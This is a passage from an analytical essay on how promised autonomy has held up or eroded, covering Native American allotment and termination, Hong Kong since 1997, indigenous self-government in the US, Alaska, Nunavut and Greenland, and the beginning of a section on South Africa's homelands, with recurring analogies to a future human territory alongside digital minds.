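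Congress did not consult the tribes, which largely opposed the idea. The Cherokee chief D. W. Bushyhead said the reformers had misunderstood the tribes, because "no people are more jealous of the personal right to property than Indians". In 1880 a minority of the House Committee on Indian Affairs warned that the supposed benefits to Native Americans were "but the pretext to get at the lands and occupy them".

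Dippel and colleagues describe the supporters of allotment as a coalition of "bootleggers and Baptists", an economist's term for people who back the same law, some out of greed and others out of principle. Bootleggers and Baptists both gained when shops had to stop selling alcohol. In the case of allotment, the reformers wanted the 25-year ban on sales, while speculators and western politicians wanted the surplus land.

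The settlers' interests explain the timing and scale of the losses better than the reformers' ideals do. The government tended to divide reservations with good farmland first. Teaching people to farm did not require selling the surplus land, which the tribes could have kept for their grandchildren. Congress also weakened the reformers' safeguards when they got in the settlers' way.

The reformers still mattered because the support of Indian rights organisations made the policy respectable. Without it, a bill to take land for settlers would have met more resistance. The Indian Rights Association, one of the main reform groups, also helped pay for Lone Wolf's lawsuit, so the reformers were not merely a cover for the speculators. Cattlemen who rented grazing land from the tribes and did not want to lose it helped pay for the lawsuit too.

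The economist Fred McChesney argued that Indian bureau officials also had an interest in allotment policy, because they were trying to protect the bureau's budget. That might explain why the bureau turned against allotment in the 1930s, when it was running out of land to manage.

But most reformers did want to end tribal government. They expected Native Americans to become ordinary citizens with their own farms. Theodore Roosevelt praised the Dawes Act in 1901 as a "mighty pulverizing engine to break up the tribal mass". *The Effect of Land Allotment on Native American Households* (Dippel and Frye, 2019) compares allotment to a welfare programme that rewards people for assimilating, since Native Americans had to show that they were "competent" before they got full title to their land. Some went to church or wore "civilized dress" to impress the federal agent. Good intentions therefore explain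 much of the loss of self-government, though most reformers had not intended Native Americans to lose their land too.

### Termination

The recovery that began in 1934 lasted less than twenty years. In August 1953 Congress passed House Concurrent Resolution 108, which declared that Native Americans should be subject to the same laws and have the same rights as other citizens "as rapidly as possible". It also named tribes that should lose their special relationship with the federal government at once. The resolution only stated policy, so each tribe's termination needed its own law. Ned Blackhawk's encyclopedia entry *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* connects these laws with the power the Court had recognised in 1903.

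Two weeks later, Public Law 280 gave five states criminal jurisdiction and some civil jurisdiction over most of the reservations inside their borders. Other states could take the same powers. The law did not require the tribes' consent until Congress amended it in 1968.

Senator Arthur Watkins of Utah, the chief sponsor of termination, compared it to the emancipation of the slaves. Termination freed Native Americans from federal supervision, which many of them resented, but it also removed federal protection, services and exemption from state tax. A digital majority could similarly argue that everyone should have the same rights, and that a human territory with its own laws is therefore an unfair privilege or an outdated form of guardianship.

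Congress terminated about 109 tribes and bands, with at least 11,500 members and 1.4 million acres. Most were very small, but the Menominee of Wisconsin and the Klamath of Oregon accounted for nearly half of the people and about four-fifths of the land. Congress chose these two partly because they were doing well. Both owned valuable forests and paid for many of their own services.

The Menominee had won $8.5 million from the government in 1951 for mismanaging their forest. They wanted to pay $1,500 of it to each member, which required an act of Congress. In June 1953 Watkins told them they would not get the money unless they accepted termination, and a meeting approved the idea 169 to 5. Weeks later another meeting rejected it 197 to 0, even though it meant losing the payments. Congress passed the termination law anyway in 1954.

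When termination took effect in 1961, the Menominee reservation of about 234,000 acres became a county, and a new company, Menominee Enterprises, took over the forest and sawmill. The tribe's 3,270 members received shares and bonds in the company but did not run it. A group of trustees elected the directors, and a Milwaukee bank voted for children and for adults whom the government considered incompetent. The company also had to pay nearly all the county's property tax. The hospital closed, and the company began selling lakeside plots to outsiders to raise money.

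These sales provoked a protest movement led in part by Ada Deer, a Menominee social worker. Its supporters won seats among the trustees and lobbied Congress, which restored the tribe's federal status in December 1973. The company still owned almost all of the forest as a single tract, so in 1975 it could transfer the land back into federal trust.

The Klamath had 2,133 members and about 860,000 acres, much of it pine forest. Their termination law let each member choose between taking a share of the tribe's property in cash and keeping an interest in the rest, but nobody could choose to keep the reservation as it was. In 1958 about 78% chose the cash, and they received roughly $43,000 each. The federal government bought most of the land sold to pay them and turned it into a national forest. A bank managed the remaining land for the 474 members who had kept an interest, until they too voted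 to sell. The tribe had lost all of this land by the mid-1970s.

Taking the money was a reasonable choice for individual Klamath members. A member who stayed in would hold a minority share in a forest that a bank controlled, without the protection that had made the reservation worth keeping. But once most members had taken the money, there was no territory left to govern. The Klamath regained their federal status in 1986, but the law that restored it returned none of the land.

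## What happened to Hong Kong's promised autonomy?

Hong Kong has lost most of its political freedom since 2020, when the 50-year promise that protected it still had 27 years to run. Unlike the Kiowa, who lost their land and income along with their self-government, Hong Kong has kept its own currency, customs and taxes, and it is one of the world's leading financial centres.

### The promise

Britain took Hong Kong Island and Kowloon from China in the nineteenth century and later leased the New Territories, most of the colony's land, until 1997. China wanted the whole colony back, and Britain could hardly have kept Hong Kong Island and Kowloon alone, because they depended on the mainland for much of their food and water. Hong Kong's people had no seat of their own at the talks between Britain and China.

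In December 1984 the UK and China signed the Sino-British Joint Declaration (*Joint Declaration of the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*), a treaty in which China undertook to give Hong Kong "a high degree of autonomy" in everything except foreign affairs and defence. Local people would run the government and the legislature. The courts would keep the common law inherited from Britain, and the final court of appeal would sit in Hong Kong instead of London. The city would issue its own money, remain a separate customs territory, and keep and spend all its own taxes. It would police itself, and Chinese troops would stay out of its internal affairs. These policies would "remain unchanged for 50 years".

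Few autonomous regions have had as much power as Hong Kong. Of the four powers that a separate power base needs, it could make its own decisions, had its own revenue and had some force through its own police, but it had no veto over changes to the arrangement itself.

### Who had the last word

The Joint Declaration left China to turn its promises into Chinese law, which the National People's Congress did in the *Hong Kong > Constitution* (1990), better known as the Basic Law. Many of its articles follow the treaty closely. But only 23 of the 59 drafting committee members came from Hong Kong, and the law gave Beijing some powers that the treaty had not mentioned.

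| | Joint Declaration (1984) | Basic Law (1990) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of autonomy | Foreign affairs and defence | Also "other matters outside the limits of the autonomy" |
| Courts | Have the power of final judgment | Have it, but Beijing can interpret the Basic Law, and the courts cannot hear cases about acts of state |
| Local laws | Hong Kong reports them to Beijing "for the record" | Beijing can also invalidate some of them |
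| Security | Hong Kong maintains public order | Hong Kong must also ban treason, secession and subversion |

Article 158 of the Basic Law gives the power to interpret that law to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for China's legislature between its yearly sessions. Hong Kong's courts can interpret the law too. But according to the text in HKU Libraries' *Textual History*, they must ask the Standing Committee for an interpretation before giving a final judgment that depends on a clause about the central government's responsibilities or its relationship with Hong Kong. The courts must follow that interpretation, but it does not affect earlier judgments.

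The Hong Kong Department of Justice notes that, under Article 159, only the National People's Congress can amend the Basic Law. An amendment must not contradict China's basic policies on Hong Kong, but no court can enforce this limit against the Congress. Article 18 lets the Congress's Standing Committee apply national laws in Hong Kong by adding them to an annex. The committee must consult the Hong Kong government first but does not need its consent.

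Britain had no means of enforcing the treaty. The Joint Declaration created no tribunal and set no penalties. It set up a liaison group of diplomats, but the group was "not an organ of power", could not supervise Hong Kong's government and closed at the start of 2000. If its members disagreed, the two governments were to consult each other. Britain could not sue at the International Court of Justice without China's agreement, because China does not accept the court's compulsory jurisdiction.

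### From 1997 to the 2019 protests

Beijing first used Article 158 at the Hong Kong government's request. In January 1999 the city's Court of Final Appeal ruled that mainland-born children of permanent residents had a right to live in Hong Kong. The government estimated that about 1.67 million people might qualify and asked Beijing for help. Critics thought the figure was inflated. In June the Standing Committee interpreted the law more narrowly. People who had already won their cases kept their rights, and many residents were relieved that fewer newcomers would come. But the government had shown that it could lose in the city's highest court and then get the result it wanted from Beijing.

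Hong Kong Legislative Council's *The Basic Law of the Hong Kong Special Administrative Region* lists further interpretations in 2004, 2005 and 2011. Hong Kong's judges asked for the 2011 interpretation, but nobody in Hong Kong had asked for the 2004 one. In it, the Standing Committee decided that the city could not start changing its electoral system until Beijing agreed that a change was needed.

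Hong Kong people could still stop some legislation. In 2003 the government introduced a bill against treason, secession and subversion, as Article 23 of the Basic Law required. Hundreds of thousands of people marched against it on 1 July. A pro-business party then turned against the timetable, which left the government without a majority. The government withdrew the bill in September, and Beijing did not impose a law of its own.

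The next dispute was about elections. Under Article 45, the "ultimate aim" is for all voters to elect the chief executive, who heads the government, from candidates nominated by a committee. In August 2014 the Standing Committee agreed to a popular vote in 2017 but allowed only two or three candidates, each backed by more than half of a committee that Beijing's allies dominated. Protesters occupied major roads for 79 days. The reform needed a two-thirds majority in the legislature, so opposition members defeated it in 2015. But they could not get a better one, and the committee went on choosing the chief executive.

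In October 2016 two new legislators who favoured independence altered their oaths to insult China. While a Hong Kong court was still considering the case, the Standing Committee interpreted Article 104, which requires an oath of allegiance, to mean that anyone who deliberately took the oath improperly lost their seat and could not retake it. Judges removed the two members, and four more in 2017, although all six had taken their oaths before the interpretation. The opposition lost its majority among the directly elected members, which allowed government supporters to change the legislature's rules to make bills harder to obstruct.

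The 2019 protests began over a bill that would have let Hong Kong send criminal suspects to mainland courts. Organisers put the crowd on 16 June at nearly two million, in a city of about seven and a half million. The government suspended the bill and eventually withdrew it, but by then protesters also wanted full democracy and an inquiry into the police. Some stormed the legislature, threw petrol bombs and wrecked businesses with mainland links. Police used tear gas and sometimes live ammunition, and made thousands of arrests. The violence had evidently not turned most voters against the movement's aims, because in November pro-democracy candidates won control of 17 of the city's 18 district councils, with turnout above 70%.

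### The National Security Law

On 30 June 2020 the Standing Committee passed a National Security Law for Hong Kong and added it to the annex under Article 18. The law took effect that night, and the public had not seen the full text until then. It punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, with sentences of up to life in prison. The chief executive chooses which judges may hear these cases, and mainland courts can try some of them. Beijing also opened a security office in the city, and its officers are outside Hong Kong's jurisdiction while on duty. The law overrides any local law that conflicts with it.

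Article 23 requires Hong Kong to pass security laws "on its own", and Article 18 allows Beijing to add only laws on foreign affairs, defence and matters outside the city's autonomy. Beijing answered that national security had always been a central responsibility, and that Hong Kong had failed to legislate for 23 years. The broad wording the drafters added in 1990 gave Beijing a legal argument. A human territory would face the same risk if it agreed a treaty with digital minds and then let them write the law implementing it.

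Opposition politicians had meanwhile been planning to use the legislature's power under the Basic Law to reject the budget. If members do so, the chief executive can dissolve the legislature, but must resign if the new members reject the budget too. In July 2020 about 600,000 people voted in unofficial primaries to choose candidates who might win a majority. Some of the organisers wanted the winners to reject every budget until the government accepted the protesters' demands.

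Prosecutors charged 47 people with conspiracy to commit subversion. The judges held that legislators could not use the budget power indiscriminately to force the government to act, and that subversion need not involve violence. They convicted 45 and in November 2024 sentenced them to between four and ten years in prison. In August 2026 the Court of Appeal let 11 of them take their case to the city's top court, according to biglychee's *In the courts* (2026), a blog post that cites Hong Kong Free Press. *In the courts* notes that Beijing could override that court too.

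Turkish Cypriot politicians used their tax veto in much the same way in 1961. A human chamber that blocked a digital government's budget to restore human pensions would also be using one legal power to gain something else. The constitution would have to protect this kind of bargaining explicitly, and someone other than the digital government's courts would have to apply that protection.

In March 2021 Beijing rewrote the electoral rules. Voters used to directly elect 35 of the legislature's 70 members and now elect 20 of 90. Adding 20 seats alone would have cut the directly elected share from 50% to 39%, and having 15 fewer directly elected seats reduced it to 22%. The national security police also check candidates before a committee vets them, and candidates cannot challenge the committee's decisions in court.

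The UK Foreign Office's *Six-monthly report on Hong Kong* (2026) records that in the December 2025 election, an election committee cast 1,458 votes to fill 40 seats, while the public cast 1.32 million votes to fill 20. No pro-democracy candidates took part. Public turnout was 31.9%, compared with 58% in 2016, before the changes.

In March 2024 the new legislature unanimously passed the kind of local security law that the old one had refused to pass. The ordinance covers treason, espionage and other offences, and it passed eleven days after the government introduced it. Members still have some independence on questions that do not threaten Beijing's control. In September 2025 they voted down a government bill to register same-sex partnerships, the first government bill they had rejected since 2021.

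### Hong Kong in 2026

Most of the organised opposition has gone. The League of Social Democrats disbanded in June 2025, and the Democratic Party, once the largest pro-democracy party, voted to dissolve that December. The day after the vote, a court convicted Jimmy Lai, the founder of the newspaper *Apple Daily*, of colluding with foreign forces and publishing seditious material. In February 2026 judges sentenced Lai, who is 78, to 20 years in prison.

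The government is also trying to seize Jimmy Lai's assets. Associated Press' *Hong Kong court hears government's bid to seize millions in assets* (2026) describes them as funds and company shares that the government links to his crimes. They are worth $15.71 million, according to The News International's *Jimmy Lai asset seizure gets postponed* (2026). Lai's lawyer argued that the seizure would be an additional punishment that went beyond the security law, and the judges postponed their ruling by up to six months.

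Joshua Wong, who became famous as a teenage activist, was due to leave prison in January 2027 after serving his sentence in the case of the 47, but in November he received ten years for colluding with foreign forces. ABC News' *Joshua Wong appeals his 10-year prison term in Hong Kong* (2026) reports that he had pleaded guilty but has appealed against the sentence. The United States, Britain and eight other countries condemned the sentence. Hong Kong's government accused them of interfering with its courts.

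The security rules are still expanding. According to Human Rights Watch's *Hong Kong* (2026), in March the police gained the power to demand suspects' passwords, and in May the government raised the national security budget by HK$5 billion to a total of HK$18 billion. It has not told the public how it spends the money. In June the government bypassed the legislature and let the chief executive classify any crime as a national security case, which makes bail much harder to get. Cheng (2026) reports in *New Hong Kong law allows national security procedures to extend* that the change can apply to older cases too.

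The restrictions also affect people who are not trying to change the political system. After a fire killed at least 168 people in a housing complex in Tai Po in November 2025, police arrested a student who had handed out flyers calling for an independent inquiry. Human Rights Watch argues that the fire shows what can happen when a society can no longer hold powerful people to account. Chief Executive John Lee did set up a review led by a judge, but the authorities had made it dangerous to campaign for a different kind of investigation.

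### Did China break the treaty?

Britain has said since 2021 that China is in continuing breach of the Joint Declaration. It repeated this on 6 November 2026 in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Sino-British Joint Declaration* (2026). China replies that the treaty was about the return of sovereignty and gives Britain no right to supervise Hong Kong after the handover. The Hong Kong government's *HKSAR Government strongly condemns and firmly rejects the UK six-monthly report* (2026) makes the same argument. It adds that the security laws protect people's rights, that no country treats those rights as absolute, and that Britain has strict security laws of its own.

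In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the Sino-British Joint Declaration a historical document that "no longer has any realistic significance", according to CGTN's *Sino-British Joint Declaration on HK 'no longer has realistic significance'*. Ku (2017), in *Grammar Matters*, doubted that he meant the whole treaty. South China Morning Post's *Beijing says Sino-British treaty on Hong Kong handover still binding* reports that a Chinese treaty official later clarified that it was still in force, but said China was keeping Hong Kong's system because of the Basic Law, not the treaty. This matters because China can amend the Basic Law without asking Britain.

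The treaty's wording gives only weak support to the view that China's promises were just a statement of its own policy. They might look that way because they appear in a paragraph that only China declares. But in a later paragraph both governments "agree to implement the preceding declarations", and under its terms the treaty and its annexes are equally binding. It would be odd for two governments to agree to implement something that one of them was free to drop.

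Whether China broke its promises depends on the promise, and Britain's case is weakest on elections. The treaty requires the legislature to be "constituted by elections" but doesn't specify who can vote or stand, and it lets Beijing appoint a chief executive after only "consultations". Britain itself held no direct elections for the colony's legislature until 1991. The 2014 decision disappointed hopes that the Basic Law had raised, but it is hard to identify a treaty provision that it broke.

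The case is much stronger on the security law. The treaty reserves only foreign affairs and defence for Beijing, makes Hong Kong responsible for public order, and promises freedom of speech, assembly and the press. It also promises independent courts. *Basic Laws of Hong Kong and Macau* (2019) argued, before the security law, that Beijing had broken that promise by improperly interpreting the Basic Law. The article suggests that the Standing Committee treat the Basic Law as a limit on its own power to interpret it. That would solve the problem, but no one else could force the Committee to do it.

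Hong Kong's top court allowed Jimmy Lai to hire a British barrister. In December 2022 the Standing Committee in Beijing then used its power to interpret the security law. It ruled that the chief executive, or a security committee the chief executive chairs, would decide such questions. Lai had to do without the barrister.

Beijing's account fits several facts that its critics can find awkward. Beijing told Hong Kong in 1990 that it would have the final say on the Basic Law, and it gave each step a legal form. It waited through the 2003 defeat and the 2014 protests, and acted after months of serious violence. It also left most of the commercial system alone. State media present the result as stability, as in Xinhua's *National security law in Hong Kong provides solid institutional safeguards*, and the street violence has stopped.

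But restoring order does not explain why the government prosecuted people for a peaceful primary or cut the number of elected seats. It also does not explain why police made another 69 national security arrests in 2025, according to the UK Foreign Office, when the streets had been quiet for years. These facts make more sense if Beijing wanted to make it impossible for an opposition to win power.

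Hong Kong's courts still sometimes rule against the government, so some critics go too far when they write as if the courts were simply an arm of the state. The UK Foreign Office's *Six-monthly report on Hong Kong* (2025) records that in March 2025 the top court overturned the convictions of three former organisers of a vigil for the victims of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Judges have also ruled against the government on gay and transgender rights, though they seem to be most independent on the issues Beijing cares about least.

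Britain's most effective response has been a new visa, created in 2021, that offered Hong Kong residents a way out. The UK Foreign Office says hundreds of thousands of people have left the city. Emigration protected them but did not restore Hong Kong's autonomy. Humans with their own territory could not count on having somewhere to emigrate to if digital minds governed everywhere else.

### Did its economy protect Hong Kong?

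A popular explanation is that China respected Hong Kong's autonomy while it needed the city's economy and stopped once it was rich itself. Hong Kong's economy did shrink relative to the mainland's. The table shows its gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of goods and services it produces in a year, as a percentage of the mainland's. The figures are rounded from World Bank data at market exchange rates.

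| Year | Hong Kong's GDP as a share of the mainland's | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 21% | China adopts the Basic Law |
| 1993 | 27% | The share peaks |
| 1997 | 18% | Britain hands over Hong Kong |
| 2003 | 10% | The government withdraws its security bill |
| 2010 | 4% | |
| 2014 | 3% | Beijing limits candidates for chief executive |
| 2020 | 2% | Beijing imposes the National Security Law |
| 2024 | 2% | Hong Kong passes its own security ordinance |

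Hong Kong's economy more than doubled in dollar terms between 1997 and 2024, but the mainland's grew about nineteenfold. Humans living beside a fast-growing digital economy could fall behind in the same way, even as their own incomes rose.

The timing fits the explanation only loosely. Most of the fall came before 2010, when Beijing was still fairly restrained. By 2020 the share had been around 3% or less for years, so it can't explain why Beijing acted then and not in 2012. Hong Kong's small share may have left Beijing with less to lose from a crackdown, but the 2019 protests gave it the motive and explain the date much better.

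Macau, a former Portuguese colony nearby, also suggests that defiance mattered more than economic size. China promised it a similar 50 years of autonomy from 1999. Its economy is far smaller than Hong Kong's and depends on casinos, yet Beijing never imposed a national security law on it, because Macau had passed its own in 2009 with little resistance. Officials there have also barred opposition candidates, so Macau is hardly a success for autonomy, but Beijing had less need to override a government that already did what it wanted.

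GDP is also a poor measure of how useful Hong Kong is to the mainland. The mainland restricts the flow of money across its borders, while Hong Kong has a freely convertible currency and commercial courts that foreign investors know. Mainland companies use it to raise money from abroad, and in 2025 new share listings raised more on Hong Kong's exchange than on any other. The Global Financial Centres Index ranked the city third that September, just behind New York and London. If usefulness to the mainland protected autonomy as a whole, Hong Kong should have kept far more of its political freedom than it has.

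Hong Kong's usefulness to the mainland better explains what survived. Beijing kept the currency, the customs border and the low taxes, which help the mainland, and removed the opposition parties and newspapers, which it saw as a threat. The UK Foreign Office found in October 2025 that Hong Kong still had autonomy over its economic, monetary and financial systems, a conclusion that worried the campaign group Hong Kong Watch (*UK Foreign Office publishes latest six-monthly report on Hong Kong*).

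Hong Kong's political and economic autonomy may not stay separate. Lai's case is partly about whether the government can take a convicted critic's company shares. Investors also have fewer places to find honest news about Chinese firms. Customs autonomy depends on foreign governments too. In 2020, the United States stopped treating Hong Kong separately in trade because it no longer considered the city autonomous enough. Even so, six years of political repression have not driven the financial industry away.

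A human territory that sold something valuable to digital minds might therefore keep whatever institutions were needed to produce it. Its elections would be safer if they were among those institutions, for example if digital investors trusted human courts only while human voters could remove the government that appointed the judges. Investors in Hong Kong turned out not to need voters to have that power.

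## When has indigenous self-government lasted, and when has a reserve been a means of exclusion?

Native American nations have regained much of their self-government since Congress abandoned its policy of termination, and Inuit in Canada and Greenland run their own governments. These arrangements have lasted for decades beside far larger and richer societies. South Africa's apartheid government also set up self-governing territories for black people, but it did so to take away their South African citizenship.

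### Recovery in the United States

In 1970 President Nixon asked Congress to reject termination and let tribes run their own affairs. The Indian Self-Determination and Education Assistance Act of 1975 lets a tribe take over a federal programme, such as a clinic or a police force, along with the money the government would have spent on it. Tribes still depend on Congress for the money, but officials who answer to tribal voters have more say in how to spend it.

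Tribes also built up businesses and courts. Their casinos took in about $44 billion in 2024, though a few tribes near big cities earned much of that. Tribal courts hear cases ranging from custody disputes to theft, but since a 1978 Supreme Court ruling, tribes have been unable to prosecute non-Native people for most crimes, even on tribal land. Congress has restored that power for domestic violence and a few other offences.

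Much of the evidence that self-government makes tribes better off comes from the Harvard Project on American Indian Economic Development, which the economist Joseph Kalt and the sociologist Stephen Cornell founded in 1987, according to Tribal Business News. In *American Indian Self-Determination*, Cornell and Kalt (2010) call self-determination the only policy that has made significant progress against poor conditions in Native communities.

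The project compared the 1990 and 2000 censuses and found that income per person, after inflation, rose by 36% on reservations with casinos and 21% on those without, against 11% for the whole country. Housing improved more for tribes without casinos, according to ICT's *Gaming just part of self-rule revival*, so gambling money cannot explain all the gains. The economists Matthew Krepps and Richard Caves studied tribes with large forests and found that where tribal foresters replaced federal ones, productivity rose and the timber sold for higher prices.

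The forestry study is more persuasive than the census comparison because it looks at who did a particular job. The census comparison leaves more room for other explanations. Well-organised tribes are more likely to take over federal programmes and might have grown faster anyway. According to the Ash Center's *In hearing, HPAIED's Joe Kalt paints strong link*, Kalt dates the start of real self-government to the late 1980s, and tribal casinos began to spread in the same years. The growth also started from a very low base, and income per person on reservations in 2000 was still less than half the national average.

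Self-government seems to work less well for people who have never governed themselves together. The economist Christian Dippel found that incomes in 2000 were about 30% lower on reservations that combined previously independent bands than on other reservations. A human territory would have the same problem on a much larger scale.

Cornell and Kalt describe the policy as a "political equilibrium" that has survived changes of party in Washington. It has probably lasted partly because tribal control appeals both to conservatives who distrust federal bureaucracy and to liberals who care about minority rights. It also places little burden on other Americans, much as Åland's autonomy places little on Finland.

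### The Supreme Court since 2020

In the 1990s an Oklahoma court convicted Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole man, of sex crimes against a child. McGirt later argued that the state had no right to try him, because he had committed the crimes on land the United States had reserved for the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. The majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) explains that the Creek Nation joined the case to defend its reservation, not McGirt.

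The Court agreed with him, 5 to 4. Congress had divided the Creek land and weakened the tribe's government, but had never passed a law ending the reservation. "If Congress wishes to withdraw its promises, it must say so," Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote, as quoted in Gaylord News' *Supreme Court affirms Muscogee (Creek) reservation status*. Oklahoma's courts soon applied the ruling to the Cherokee, Chickasaw, Choctaw and Seminole too, so most of eastern Oklahoma is now reservation land.

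*McGirt* restored the tribes' jurisdiction without returning any land to them or taking anyone's house. The Choctaw courts' caseload has since grown by 1,000%, according to KGOU's *6 years post-McGirt ruling, Choctaw court system managing caseload expanded by 1,000%* (2026). Congress could still end the reservations by saying so clearly, because the Court left *Lone Wolf* in place.

In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), after one justice in the *McGirt* majority had died, the Court ruled 5–4 that states can prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on reservations. Lawyers had generally thought that only the federal government could do this. The majority reasoned that a reservation is part of the surrounding state, which has jurisdiction unless something takes it away. Congress's silence, which had protected the tribe in *McGirt*, now favoured the state. A founding law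 for a human territory should specify who holds any power it does not mention.

*Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023) was a clearer win for the tribes. By 7 votes to 2, the Court upheld a 1978 law that gives Native families priority in fostering and adopting Native children. It did so partly because Congress has broad power over tribal affairs, so to keep the law, the tribes had to defend the same power that had allowed Congress to break the Kiowa treaty. The Court did not decide whether the law discriminates by race, because no party in the case had the right to raise the question. A future ruling that it does could threaten many other laws that treat tribes separately.

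The week after *Brackeen*, the Court ruled 5–4 that the Navajo Nation's 1868 treaty did not require the government to take active steps to secure water for the Navajo. Water is so scarce on their reservation that many homes have no running supply. A people can therefore have land and even water rights under a treaty, but no practical way to get enough water.

Courts are still deciding how far tribal power extends. In October 2026 the Pawnee Nation lost a challenge by 2 votes to 1, when a court upheld a decision giving the Environmental Protection Agency "unconditional authority" over tribal lands in Oklahoma (Wild, 2026, *Court Upholds Environmental Protection Agency's Authority Over Tribal Lands in Oklahoma*). Another judge has let tribes sue Oklahoma officials who demand state hunting and fishing licences from tribal citizens on reservations, according to Law360's *Okla. Tribes' Hunting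 Rights Suits Can Fire Away, Judge Says*. Pablo (2026), in *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases*, describes disputes over whether the Osage Nation still has a reservation and what authority the Muscogee have over citizens of other tribes.

### Alaska and Nunavut

Alaska Natives had never signed treaties giving up their land, and in 1966 the Secretary of the Interior stopped most transfers of federal land in Alaska until their claims were settled. Two years later, companies found a huge oilfield on the Arctic coast. They needed to build a pipeline across the disputed land, which gave Alaska Natives unusual bargaining power.

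The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 paid Alaska Natives $962.5 million and gave them about 44 million acres, roughly an eighth of the state. In return, it ended their claims to the rest, including their traditional hunting and fishing rights. A meeting of Native delegates accepted the terms by 511 votes to 56.

The land and most of the money went to 12 regional corporations and about 200 village ones. Each Alaska Native alive on the day the act passed could get 100 shares in a regional corporation, but children born later got none. Shareholders could not sell their shares for twenty years. As the ban's end approached, many people feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and their land, so Congress extended the ban indefinitely. It also let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift the ban or to issue shares to younger people.

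Some corporations have become very large businesses, though one had to file for bankruptcy in 1986. The corporations own land but do not govern it. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that a Native village could not tax a contractor working on land the village owned, because land from the settlement is not "Indian country". Alaska's tribes therefore have governments with almost no territory.

In 1992, Inuit in northern Canada approved by a large majority an agreement that covered both land and government. They gave up their claim to most of the land in exchange for C$1.1 billion, ownership of about 18% and the promise of a new territory, Nunavut, which was created in 1999. Inuit organisations hold this 18% for all Inuit and can transfer it only to one another or to a government. Canada's constitution protects the agreement.

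Nunavut has a public government, in which every adult citizen who lives there can vote. Inuit control it because they make up about 85% of the territory's roughly 40,000 people. If enough outsiders moved in, Inuit would lose control of the government but keep their land. A human territory that admitted digital residents could also separate land ownership from government by giving the land to a body that only humans belong to.

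The territory raises very little of its own money. The Government of Nunavut's *2026-27 Budget Highlights* (2026) forecasts C$3,503 million in revenue, of which 70% (C$2,468 million, or roughly C$60,000 for each resident) comes from federal transfers and 6% from taxes.

Nunavut receives another C$647 million under agreements that specify how it must spend the money, according to RCI's *More money for health, community infrastructure in Nunavut's $3.7B budget*. Federal agencies are paying the territory almost exactly that amount this year, based on figures in RCI's *Nunavut Premier proposes doubling child benefits* (2026). If this is the same money, Ottawa provides about 89% of Nunavut's revenue.

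The form of the payment matters as well as its size. Most of it comes through a formula set by law, according to the Government of Canada's *Letters to Provinces and Territories* (2024), so ministers cannot simply cut it after a quarrel. Parliament could change the formula, but it would have to do so openly, and the change would affect two other territories.

### Greenland

Greenland has far more power than either. Its roughly 57,000 people, most of them Inuit, got home rule from Denmark in 1979 and voted for wider self-government in 2008. The *Act on Greenland Self-Government* (Danish Prime Minister's Office, 2009) lets Greenland make its own laws in every field it has taken over, and take over many more, including the police and courts. Denmark keeps foreign and security policy. Nobody owns land privately, but people and companies can get permission to use it.

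The act set Denmark's yearly grant at DKK 3,439.6 million in 2009 and links it to Danish prices and wages. A human chamber would struggle to win this kind of protection against inflation later. ArcticToday's *The Greenlandic economy* puts the grant at about half of Greenland's government revenue and the equivalent of about a fifth of its economy. FXStreet's *Greenland has only limited impact of the Danish economy* (2026) reports that it is only about 0.3% of Denmark's public spending.

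Greenland also keeps the revenue from its minerals, but Denmark cuts the grant by half of anything above DKK 75 million a year. If Greenland earned DKK 1,075 million, it would lose DKK 500 million of the grant and be DKK 575 million better off. The grant would reach zero when mineral revenue reached about DKK 6,954 million in 2009 prices (75 + 2 × 3,439.6). In 2023, Greenland's mines and quarries had a total output of only DKK 197 million.

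Greenlanders can decide to become independent, but the final agreement also needs the consent of Denmark's parliament. Greenland's reliance on Denmark's grant makes this legal right hard to use. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Slowdown in growth and major challenges ahead* reports that Greenland's treasury ran critically short of cash in the second half of 2025, and projects that the population will fall by 20% by 2050.

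| | Alaska | Nunavut | Greenland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Native corporations own about an eighth of the state | Inuit organisations own about 18% | No private ownership |
| Powers | Corporations cannot govern, and tribes have little territory | Public government with authority over most local matters | Own laws in most domestic fields |
| Main revenue | Corporate profits | Federal transfers | Taxes and the Danish grant |
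| Dependence on transfers | Low for corporations, high for many villages | 70–89% of revenue | About half of revenue |

The most serious threat to Greenland in recent years has come from the United States, not Denmark. President Trump wanted the island and for a time would not rule out taking it by force. According to *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark* (Sutherland, 2026), early in 2026 he threatened tariffs on European allies until the United States gained control of Greenland, and suggested that he might leave NATO. He later backed down, and the United States, Denmark and Greenland signed a defence agreement in September.

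The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* reaffirms Denmark's sovereignty and Greenlanders' right to self-determination. It also lets the United States expand its existing base and open two more sites, and under it, the United States "may establish additional defense areas". The details require mutual agreement, and disputes go up to ministers. The article does not specify what happens if the ministers also disagree.

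Trump said the deal gave the United States "permanent control" of Greenland's security, while Greenland and Denmark insisted that they had ceded no sovereignty, according to The Irish Times' *Greenland and Denmark say US deal does not cede territory's sovereignty* (2026). The deal has no end date. ABC News' *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump* (2026) explains that if Greenland becomes independent, it must stay in NATO and take on Denmark's obligations. Greenlanders therefore still have the right to leave Denmark, but not to choose their own defence policy afterwards.

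Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November by 16 votes to 0, with 7 abstentions. "There are no benefits, no money to our society," one mayor complained in KSL's *Greenland approves security deal with Denmark and US*. Denmark's parliament then approved it by 109 votes to 0, according to ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026).

Still, Greenland's government negotiated and signed the deal itself, whereas nobody represented Hong Kong's people in 1984. The pressure may have made Denmark more generous. High North News reported that in September 2025 Denmark promised an extra DKK 1.6 billion for Greenland over four years. A small territory can do well when two powers compete for its goodwill, and humans could benefit in the same way if digital minds were divided among rival states.

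### South Africa's homelands

Laws passed in 1913 and 1936 set aside about 13% of South Africa for its black majority. From 1959 the apartheid government called these reserves the homelands of separate black nations, and there were eventually ten. A 1970 law made every black South African a citizen of one of these homelands, including people who had never been there.

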